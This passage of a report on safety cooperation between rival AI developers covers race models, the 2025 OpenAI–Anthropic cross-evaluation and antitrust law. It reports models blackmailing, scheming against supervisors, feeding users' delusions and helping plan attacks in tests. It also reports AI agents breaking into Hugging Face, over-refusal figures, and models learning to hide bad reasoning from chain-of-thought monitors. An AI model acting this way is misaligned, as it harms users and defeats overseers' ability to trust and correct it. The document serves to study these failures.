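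In the model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But it is sometimes safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the maximum capability is also 0.5, the risk is 67% when they know both capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own.

Lower enmity can also offset the danger of knowing more about a rival's capabilities. Two hostile teams that keep their capabilities private face a 33% risk. If they told each other everything and halved their enmity in the process, the risk would fall to 23%. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that working together can reduce hostility, and cites in support Armstrong and colleagues, who suggested that joint projects and shared discoveries might do so. Their suggestion is plausible, but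 they didn't test it. They chose the level of enmity themselves and calculated the resulting risk.

### What to tell a rival

In the race model, the danger comes from knowing how close the follower is. Sharing information about safety tests is different because it helps a rival predict whether a company will keep its word. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts separate safety measures from source code, science and capabilities, much as Bostrom did.

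A company trying to build trust could therefore tell a rival which tests it runs before a release, who has the authority to stop a release, and whether it has followed its own rules. It could keep secret an unreleased model's scores, the computing power behind it and the date of the next large training run. It has less reason to hide a released model's capabilities, since anyone can measure them.

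Some facts, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, show both how dangerous the model is and how good it is. Instead of the score, the company could report only that the model had crossed an agreed danger threshold and which safeguards it had added in response. OpenAI's plan to publish its perplexity figures would give rivals more information than that.

A pacing agreement conflicts with secrecy about capabilities, because the partners can't keep to a pace that nobody measures. They could give the figures to an outside body that reported only whether each company had complied. Armstrong and colleagues noted that keeping everything about capability secret can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

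### Where the race model fits badly

The model has one winner, but Askell and colleagues thought AI development might be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead and nobody finishes. They also cited research suggesting that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' mistakes. If coming second is profitable, a company has less reason to treat a rival's success as a disaster, so enmity should be lower. Even in a perpetual race, though, the pressure remains if the companies are close together, as they were in 2026.

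The set of teams in the model is also fixed. In the example above, the leader was 0.3 ahead, had an enmity of 0.5 and could maintain a safety level of 0.6. If a newcomer with the same enmity appeared only 0.1 behind, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2. An agreement between the two original teams would not prevent this. Two American developers estimating their exposure should therefore count what they might lose to a company outside the agreement, such as one in China.

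The most doubtful assumption is that safety always slows development. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that teams need some safety to be effective in the real world. The Hugging Face incident supports this. According to TheWrap, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August. A company that has to move that many engineers to repairs has not gained much speed by cutting corners.

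This objection applies mainly to failures that hurt the company itself. Customers notice when an agent deletes their files, so a developer has its own reasons to prevent that. They are much less likely to notice whether the developer spent two extra months checking for a small risk to the public. The assumption that safety is only a cost is closer to the truth for such precautions.

### When players copy whoever is winning

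Another criticism of the 2013 model, from Han and colleagues' research agenda, is that its teams never adapt to one another. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied adaptation in *To regulate or not* using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. They simulated 100 players who raced each other in pairs. Some always followed safety procedures, some never did, and others began safely and then copied what their opponent did in the previous round.

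In the main example, unsafe players moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but risked a setback that would wipe out their winnings. In a short race, nearly all the reward came from reaching the end first. Two unsafe players would share the prize sooner if they avoided a setback, so their payoff was 1.5 × (1 − risk) times that of two safe players. When the risk exceeded 33%, everyone would have been better off if all had played safely.

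But individual players had a reason to be unsafe even at much higher risks. A safe player won half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player could win the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one. If opponents were equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety was the better choice only when the risk exceeded 78%. Between 33% and 78%, players drifted towards unsafe behaviour that left them all worse off. Han and colleagues concluded that regulation would help in this range but could do harm at lower risks.

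In a long race, the earnings from each round mattered more than the final prize, and the safe and conditional players usually came to dominate. So a rival's belief about how long the race will last is evidence of how it will behave. If its chief executive expects AGI within two years, the company has less to gain from a reputation for keeping promises.

The model has no data behind it, as Han and colleagues acknowledged. Its hundred players, who copy one another, are also a poor likeness of three or four companies that have lawyers and remember past dealings. Han and colleagues counted only the benefits to the players. They found that the results held when the players shared the setbacks, but the model did not include the general public. A 30% chance of disaster falls in what they called the "innovation zone", where speed is supposedly best for everyone, but it might not be best for people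 who would suffer the disaster without owning any of the prize.

### A claimed proof of cooperation

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) makes the bolder claim that cooperation in AGI development can be stable under certain conditions. In this model, developers repeatedly decide whether to cooperate and share information. Sharing adds to a pool of knowledge that benefits everyone, developers face random audits for cheating, and new developers enter from time to time. According to Young's theorem, there is an equilibrium in which everyone always cooperates, provided that sharing is valuable enough, audits don't take too many resources, and punishment is credible.

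The argument compares what a cheat gains today with what it loses later. In the earlier example, cheating pays $120 million once and cooperation pays $100 million every round. Young's formula gives the same answer for this example as before, a one-in-six chance of another round.

The paper only sketches the proof. The sketch relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every act of cheating, although Young assumes elsewhere that an audit catches cheating only 80% of the time. This matters less if every act of cheating is audited. In the example, an 80% chance of detection raises the required chance of another round from one in six to one in five. But if audits are rare and each act has only a 20% chance of being caught, the required chance rises to one in two. Young also seems to make a sign error by entering the punishment as a positive payoff, so in the formula a harsher punishment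 makes cooperation harder to sustain.

Even a correct proof would be little help to a company in estimating *p*. Cooperation can be stable once everyone expects it, but universal distrust can be just as stable, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a group of real companies will reach.

### Is racing against the racers' own interest?

If racing hurts even the winner, a rival that understands this should be easier to trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing does hurt the winner, writing mainly about states, particularly the United States and China. They begin with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them, then revise them one at a time.

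| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because it would increase risks, including war and loss of control over AI. It would also leave less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

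A small lead may not let any developer dominate the others, which lowers the value of winning. Rivals could steal the winner's model, distil it or sabotage its data centre.

The last line of the table is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can settle for a hare alone, so each will hunt the stag only if they trust the other to do the same. With these payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one-in-three figure is only illustrative.

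Their conclusion depends heavily on the final step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect what cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, could achieve. Before that step, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. A sceptic who doubts that rivals can cooperate well enough to justify the increase can accept the rest of the argument and keep racing.

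One objection to cooperating is that the rival may race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if that is certain, though racing would then be the better choice in their final table. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to do so. This is a good reason not to assume that the rival will race, but a company still has to estimate *p*.

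### How the leading developers score

Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic don't inspire much trust. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (June 2026) suggested that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without their intense rivalry. Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) blames the deep schism between them for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models. In the race model's terms, enmity between them is high and the follower is close behind the leader.

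There are some signs of improvement. In 2025 each company tested the other's models, so both have done their part in at least one exchange. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Endorsements are easy to make, but OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already begun by then.

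Two months later Altman still said he didn't know whether Anthropic's development was safe. He said it the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, so he had a commercial reason to raise doubts. But if he was being frank, he had not yet learned enough about Anthropic's safety practices from the joint work to trust the company.

Shared gains and risks seem to give the companies a much stronger reason to cooperate. Altman has called for common safety standards and more transparency among competitors, and each company can see that OpenAI lost engineers and faced lawsuits because of the Hugging Face break-in. An accident at one developer could also bring stricter rules for all of them.

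The advantage from cheating is harder to judge. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration. Leads are short, and the leaders have predicted a short race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, as saying human-level AI is "probably three to five years away". But Brockman expects access to computing power to increasingly decide the competition. If he is right, a company would gain little by skipping a safety test but much more by breaking an agreement to pause, because it could use its computing power while its rivals' stood idle.

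Exposure depends almost entirely on the project. Suppose a company puts *p*, the chance that its rival will cooperate, at 60% and is considering an exchange of test methods. Mutual cooperation would be worth $20 million to the company, and cheating a cooperative rival would be worth $16 million. If the company shared its methods and got nothing back, it would lose $1 million. It should go ahead, because its estimate of *p* is well above the 20% it needs. Now suppose the same two companies discuss a three-month pause in training. Mutual cooperation would be worth $100 million and cheating $90 million, but pausing alone would cost $300 million. The company would need to be 97% sure that its rival would pause too, and the evidence available in 2026 could not justify that much confidence.

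The White House accord will soon provide a little more evidence. According to CNA, the six signatories have agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Hiring an auditor costs companies this large very little, so meeting the December deadline should raise a rival's estimate of *p* only slightly, while missing it should lower the estimate a good deal.

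## Choosing a first joint safety project

A company that gives its rival a 60% chance of keeping its word shouldn't stake a training run on that rival. It can still afford a small project in which a cheating partner could do little harm. Five criteria help to find one:

- Little secrecy at risk: the rival learns almost nothing it could use to build or sell a better model.
- Benefit to both: each company gets something it could not easily produce alone. If only one of them gains, the other will lose interest as soon as it gets busy.
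- A checkable result: each company can verify what the other delivered, ideally by trying it on its own models.
- A short term: the project ends within about three months, before a new model or a new executive changes everybody's plans.
- An easy exit: either side can leave without a penalty and without abandoning something valuable.

The first criterion reduces what a company loses if it cooperates alone, and the second raises what both companies gain if neither cheats. The other three limit how long a company can keep cooperating with a partner that cheats.

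A project can also carry too little risk, because a rival proves little by keeping a promise that involves no sacrifice. So the first project should require something a company wouldn't give for publicity alone, such as six weeks of good engineers' time or permission to publish an embarrassing result.

### Scoring the candidates

Felstead lists seven forms of direct collaboration between AI developers and gives a rationale for each, but doesn't rank them. One, an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, is far too demanding for a first project. The table below scores the other six from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The scores are rough judgements, and a company should redo them with a particular rival in mind.

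| Form | Little secrecy at risk | Benefit to both | Checkable result | Short term | Easy exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-evaluation of released models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Exchange of safety methods | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Incident sharing | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pooled computing for safety work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Joint test models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
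| Common standards | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Cross-evaluation scores well mainly because a rival can already buy access to a released model. It loses a point because the results depend on how the tester grades the answers. Exchanging methods scores nearly as well if the methods are tests rather than training recipes. The recipient can try a test on its own model the same week, but the developer that shared it can't take the idea back if the partnership ends.

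Incident sharing may have the largest benefit, as the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in suggest. But a company can't tell whether its rival has reported every incident, so incident sharing works better as a second project, or through an existing channel such as the Frontier Model Forum.

Pooled computing is easy to measure, but the partner with more computers contributes most of it. Rivals could instead build a joint test model purely for safety experiments, for instance one deliberately trained to lie, to see whose detector finds the lying. That would be useful, but it takes many months, and the partners would have to discuss how they train models, which is what they most want to hide. Discussing standards takes little effort, but agreeing on them takes a long time, and they can end up so vague that every member already complies.

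### The cross-evaluation of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tried the top-scoring option in June and early July 2025, when each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models. Both companies published their findings on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in its own account (OpenAI, 2025).

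OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other little more access than they gave their customers. Each used the other's public API, the interface through which paying developers send requests to a model. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic examined two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The only special access came from both companies relaxing some of the safety filters external to the models, because these would have blocked the tests.

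Neither company shared weights or unreleased models. Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models, so it had to leave out every test that depended on it. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools didn't work well with the interface o3-pro required.

Anthropic relied mostly on a Claude-based agent that played the user in long simulated conversations, starting from 250 scenarios. Claude Opus 4 scored about 1,250 of these conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. OpenAI's tests were more standardised. They checked whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user contradicts them, resists jailbreaks, makes up facts (hallucination) or schemes against the people it works for.

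In its hallucination tests, OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they seldom gave false answers but were less useful. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also hallucinated more. In a second test, of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models, so they differed mainly in how often they guessed. OpenAI had turned off web browsing to make the tests difficult, because the questions were almost trivial for current models with browsing on.

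The most alarming results involved misuse. Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help simulated users plan terrorist attacks, make bombs and shop for nuclear materials, and that a simple, direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 gave some of the same help but resisted more, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. The models had some filters relaxed and often had instructions that encouraged cooperation, so an ordinary ChatGPT user might not have got the same help.

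Every model except o3 struggled somewhat with sycophancy, meaning agreeing with users or praising them too much. In the worst cases, a model first advised a deluded user to seek help, then began to encourage the delusion a few messages later. This was most common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. In one conversation, even o3 accepted a simulated cancer patient's story that her oncologist was poisoning her. Bowman and colleagues published scores for sycophancy and misuse but no rates, and cautioned that the absolute scores meant little because they depended on which scenarios the agent explored.

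Both companies also put models in situations meant to elicit misbehavior. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo Research, 100 times each. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool and then met a problem that the tool would solve. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. Anthropic's scenarios gave models a chance to commit blackmail. In a version it had adapted for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 committed blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%.

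### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and Anthropic got opposite results on which company's models refuse too much. OpenAI's figure of 70% makes Claude look far too cautious. In Anthropic's tests, the most cautious model was OpenAI's o3, which refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both findings can be true because OpenAI counted refusals to state a fact the model wasn't sure of, while Anthropic counted refusals to do harmless work that sounded dangerous.

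The two companies' accounts of misuse differ in tone. OpenAI described Anthropic's findings as broadly in line with its own efforts to reduce "disallowed content, such as hate speech or illicit advice". A reader of OpenAI's account alone would not guess that the illicit advice included how to weaponise anthrax. OpenAI's first lesson from Anthropic's tests was that its reasoning models had done well, which was true but was also the most favourable result.

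The two companies also disagreed about how much work the exchange had been. OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run" and hoped the exchange would be a model for the industry. Anthropic thought such efforts required "substantial logistical investment" and expected them to remain a small part of its safety testing. It preferred to release its test materials publicly, which reaches more developers and needs no negotiation.

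Neither report can show whose models are safer, because each company's tests are best at finding the flaws its own models have. Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems, and OpenAI developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. This is also why the exchange was worthwhile, since a company that has spent a year fixing the faults its own tests can find needs someone else's tests to find others.

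Some of the bad scores were the tester's fault. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software it had built for Claude, and in about 6% of conversations GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors, often by announcing an action and then not taking it. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, a landlord asked how to keep disabled people and families with babies out of an apartment building without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to choose tenants and explained the fair housing rules, but the grader failed it. After reading many such cases, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test came from grading errors.

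Partners in a future exchange could avoid much of this with two days' work. Before the tests, each developer should check that its own model runs properly on the rival's software. Afterwards, each developer should read 50 randomly chosen conversations that its model failed and dispute any grades it thinks are wrong.

### What the companies changed

It is hard to find a change that either company made because of the other's tests. OpenAI pointed to GPT-5, which it considered much better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. But GPT-5 launched in early August, only about a month after the testing ended, and OpenAI noted that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. It had also changed the standing instructions it gives its models, which it expected to reduce sycophancy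 for many users. Each company tested its own new model, and neither report links an improvement to a particular finding by the other side.

The exchange probably improved the tests more than the models. Bowman and colleagues said it helped them improve their tools, and OpenAI re-examined some of its evaluations. That is a reasonable result for a first project, but it does not show that either company behaved more safely because of it.

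### A second round that may never have happened

OpenAI and Anthropic have published no results from a second round, but they tried to arrange one, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (21 September 2026). The companies and their lawyers worked early that year on a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden risks in each other's models, according to SBS's summary of the report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. The Information's source didn't know whether they had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

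Later accounts conflict on whether the talks ended. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), which is based on The Information's story, describes the negotiations as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a claim from a podcast summarizing the coverage that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Both accounts are secondhand, so neither settles whether the talks ended.

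The draft would have made the arrangement firmer but not much broader. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through the API, as in 2025, and neither would have kept the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that the draft excluded unreleased models. The draft would therefore not have covered the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

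The promise not to keep data would make distillation harder, but it could also make the results harder to check. A tester that has to delete every answer can't defend its findings when the developer disputes them. To solve this, the developer could keep the full record of the conversations, while the tester keeps its questions, its scores and a digital fingerprint of each conversation. Neither side could then alter the record without the other noticing.

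Ehsan argues that liability makes voluntary cross-testing unstable. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, the warning becomes evidence in the next lawsuit. A company that never agreed to the tests has no such warning on file. The argument is plausible, especially for tests before a release. But in 2025 both companies published unflattering findings about models already on sale, so fear of lawsuits doesn't always prevent cross-testing.

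Elon Musk has called for the more demanding version, in which rivals review each other's models before release. He proposed this in a July interview, as Fortune reported, and again at a September conference. Altman has instead supported independent assessors inside each company. According to ITPro, the agreements OpenAI signed in November will let Apollo Research examine some unreleased models. The draft would have given Anthropic less access than that. An assessor that sells no models is probably a better choice for this work, though its visits do nothing to build trust between OpenAI and Anthropic.

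The companies' other safety talks have grown to include Google DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* traces them to July 2026, when Hassabis proposed an American standards body for AI. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, compares the work to the way airlines and aircraft makers have cooperated on safety for decades. Neither article names a test, a model or a deadline. For now, the talks seem to be about standards, which tied for last in the table.

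### Papers written with rivals

Researchers at rival companies can also write a paper together, which takes fewer resources than cross-evaluation and requires no access to anyone's models. The best-known recent example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper that Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published in July 2025. Its roughly forty authors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

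A chain of thought is a reasoning model's working text. If the model is planning to cheat, it may write the plan down, and a person or another model reading the text can catch it. "Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" described this opportunity as valuable but fragile. If a developer penalises a model for bad thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down while it goes on cheating. Future models might also reason in a form nobody can read. The paper recommended that developers measure how well an outsider can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

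The authors contributed arguments, a list of research questions and their reputations, but their employers contributed no models or data and made no commitments. No company signed the paper as a company, and it set no deadline for measuring anything. It does well on three of the five criteria (secrecy, term and exit), but it gives a partner almost nothing to check.

Developers have partly followed the paper's recommendations. In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations of how well people or other models can monitor a chain of thought, the kind of measurement the paper had called for. But OpenAI's researchers had already warned against penalising models for their thoughts in March 2025, four months before the joint paper, so the company might well have done the work anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that rewards its Claude Mythos Preview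 model access to the model's reasoning during part of its training. Though accidental, this created the pressure the paper had warned about, and the paper's recommendation did not help catch the error because it included no checking procedure.

The cross-evaluation shows how rivals could add to each other's safety work. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and noticed that o3 was typically very explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even as it deceived. A monitor that works on o3 might therefore miss the same behaviour in Claude. Anthropic couldn't make the same comparison because OpenAI kept its models' reasoning private. In a good follow-up, each company would give the other's safety team a few hundred chains of thought, including some from models that went on to cheat, and see how many of the cheating cases the other's monitor catches.

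Joint papers can offer more than advice, as OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 paper on learning from human feedback did. But the more one contains, the more carefully someone should check it for commercially valuable information before publication.

### Four ways a first project fails

One common failure is to test only outdated models. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were already out, as SQ Magazine noted. The delay was only about seven weeks, and an older model is a sensible choice for a trial run because less is at stake. Testing older models becomes a failure if the partners never go on to test current ones. The warning sign is that when the results come out, the company's customers are using a newer model that the rival has no plans to test. An agreement can prevent this by giving the rival 30 days after each major release to repeat the tests.

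Partners may also publish only what flatters them. The 2025 reports mostly don't have this problem. Bowman and colleagues disclosed that Claude models were more successful at covert sabotage than OpenAI's, though they thought most of the difference came from how well the models worked with Anthropic's tools. OpenAI reported that Claude did slightly better than o3 when users tried to override the developer's instructions. But Anthropic ran only a selection of its tests, and readers can't know what the others would have found. Two warning signs are that the list of tests is first published with the results, and that every weakness a company admits to is already gone from its latest model. The partners should publish the list before they begin, and each should be allowed to correct the other's facts but not to veto its conclusions.

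Lack of follow-up is the easiest failure to spot, since no date is set for another round and nobody can name a change that came out of the first. More than a year after the 2025 exchange, it is the most serious criticism of that project. A shared list would help, showing each finding, the person responsible, the fix and the date when the rival will retest it. If most of the entries are still blank after six months, the project was mainly publicity.

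The last danger is that the collaboration depends on a few people who happen to get along. Anthropic's report thanks three people at OpenAI and one at Apollo Research for making the exchange possible. Two of them, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, also co-wrote the chain-of-thought paper. Zaremba promoted joint testing in the press as well, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Most cooperation starts with enthusiasts like these, but they change jobs, and their employers quarrel. In 2025, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, as SQ Magazine noted. The warning sign is the same few names on every joint project, with no deputy, budget or written agreement behind them. A company can test for this by having its usual contact take a month's leave and checking whether the rival's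 questions still get answered.

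## Keeping cooperation within competition law

A joint safety project is an agreement between competitors, and judges have long been suspicious of such agreements. Before its engineers start talking to a rival's engineers, a company needs to know which projects could get it sued.

In the United States, the main risk comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

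Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to charge at least $20 a month, a court would rule the agreement illegal without asking whether $20 was a fair price. Courts normally treat agreements to divide up customers or restrict output the same way. They judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, and the companies can reply that the agreement also helps competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have helped competition just as much.

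The choice between the two usually decides the case. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a naked restriction on output, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict output.

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it. But an agreement need not be written down, and a court can infer one from what companies said and did.

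The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all enforce the law. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers convinced a court that an illegal slowdown had made their subscriptions worth $2 a month less for a year. They would have lost $240 million, and the companies would owe them $720 million.

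### The engineers who blamed competition

The most awkward precedent for AI developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and so endanger the public. The Supreme Court held, without deciding whether this was true, that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

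The usual case for slowing AI is very similar: competition makes developers cut corners, so they should agree to compete less.

The ruling still allows safety arguments that are also arguments about competition. Suppose hospitals refuse to buy AI agents because they can't tell the careful developers from the careless ones. A common safety test would help them choose, and developers would then compete to do well on it. A court can count that as a benefit. A three-month halt in training that makes a biological attack less likely is much harder to defend, because most of the people it protects aren't customers. One expert panelist in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the 1978 ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing such benefits against harm to competition.

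### The position in Europe

European Union law has similar rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that promote technical progress and meet certain other conditions, such as giving consumers a fair share of the benefit. A separate regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects, but competitors normally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, which the leading AI developers might well exceed.

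The Commission doesn't need to find a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a senior official's view that concerted practices or exchanges of information are enough, though he was talking about pricing algorithms.

In the closest European precedent, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. Much of the carmakers' cooperation on technical development was legitimate, but they also used their meetings to hold back a technology that protected the public. Regulators have good reason to keep this case in mind when they examine private talks between AI developers.

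### Five arrangements, least exposed first

The more directly an arrangement limits what customers can buy, the greater the legal risk.

Sharing attack reports is the safest form of cooperation. A plaintiff would have to argue that the reports were a cover for exchanging business secrets, or that large developers were putting start-ups at a disadvantage by keeping warnings to themselves. Both risks are easy to reduce. A report should describe the attack, the models it works on and the defence, without mentioning customers, prices or launch dates. Only security staff should receive it, and any developer that can protect the information should be able to join the group. Each company should then decide for itself how to respond, because an agreement to withdraw models until someone found a fix would be much riskier.

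Cross-evaluation of released models adds little risk, since any customer can run similar tests. Testing unreleased models is riskier because, as Felstead warns, access to one could let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. If each company knew what the other was about to launch, both might compete less. The partners can reduce this risk with a "clean team" of testers who have no say in product plans and pass on only the safety findings. Each side should also remain free to publish. A clause barring either company from telling customers whose model did worse would protect both from embarrassment but remove a reason to compete on safety.

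A common test standard is riskier because it can shut competitors out. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law, was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wiring. Makers of steel tubing, who argued that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and they won by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against Allied Tube, the largest of the steel-tubing makers. Large AI developers could do something similar with a test that costs $5 million to run, or one that no open-weight model could pass. To avoid this, the group writing the standard should include start-ups, open-weight developers and customers, publish its reasons, and let anyone appeal. The standard should be voluntary and specify how a model must behave, leaving each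 developer to decide how to train it.

Rivals that agree on release conditions promise not to sell a model until it meets a requirement. The three-month testing promise in the earlier payoff example is one such condition. Holland & Knight describes another, under which a model that can break into computer systems at a certain success rate would need specific safety certifications before further development or release. A plaintiff would argue that the competitors had agreed to keep products off the market, and the companies would answer that they had agreed on a minimum standard of quality. A fixed waiting period weakens the companies' answer, because a developer that finished its tests in five weeks would still have to wait the full three months.

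Each company is safer announcing its own release policy and keeping the right to change it without asking the others. An independent body can recommend the tests, but the companies should not punish a rival that ignores them. The companies also should not discuss launch dates with each other.

A pacing agreement is the most exposed, because limiting output is its whole purpose. Felstead analyses four ways to arrange a pause, which he takes from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

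- Each developer decides alone whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern.
- Developers sign a contract to pause when a test finds a dangerous capability in any of their models. A court may well treat this as illegal per se.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. This may still work like a joint restriction on output, but objective tests and an independent auditor would give the companies a better case for the rule of reason.
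- A law requires the pause. Obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The auditor version spares rivals from showing each other their figures, but two recent cases about hotel prices show that using an intermediary doesn't remove the legal risk. In both, guests sued over casino hotels' use of the same company's pricing software. In July 2026 a federal appeals court let a claim against Atlantic City hotels go ahead, relying on allegations that each hotel supplied private data, knew its rivals did too and largely followed the software's recommendations. The appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The allegations differed, but a pacing auditor that collected private data from every developer and told them all when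 to stop would be uncomfortably close to the Atlantic City case.

A court might not treat a pacing agreement as illegal per se. Felstead notes that courts sometimes hesitate to apply that rule to arrangements they have little experience with. Nobody has much experience with pacing agreements. If a court didn't apply the rule, the companies could try to justify the agreement, but the engineers' case would still make that difficult.

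OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This promise may be risky under competition law. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the other developer's consent to assist it. The two would then have an agreement that could restrict output.

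Companies that want to slow down without an agreement should record their own reasons when they decide to do so. Anthropic's postponed training run and OpenAI's pause were separate decisions, but a court might not believe they were separate if it later found that each company had privately asked the other what it would do.

### Three partial protections

Congress has already given joint research some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can collect only its actual losses. In the example above, damages would fall from $720 million to $240 million. The Act also lets partners who win a case recover their legal fees in some circumstances.

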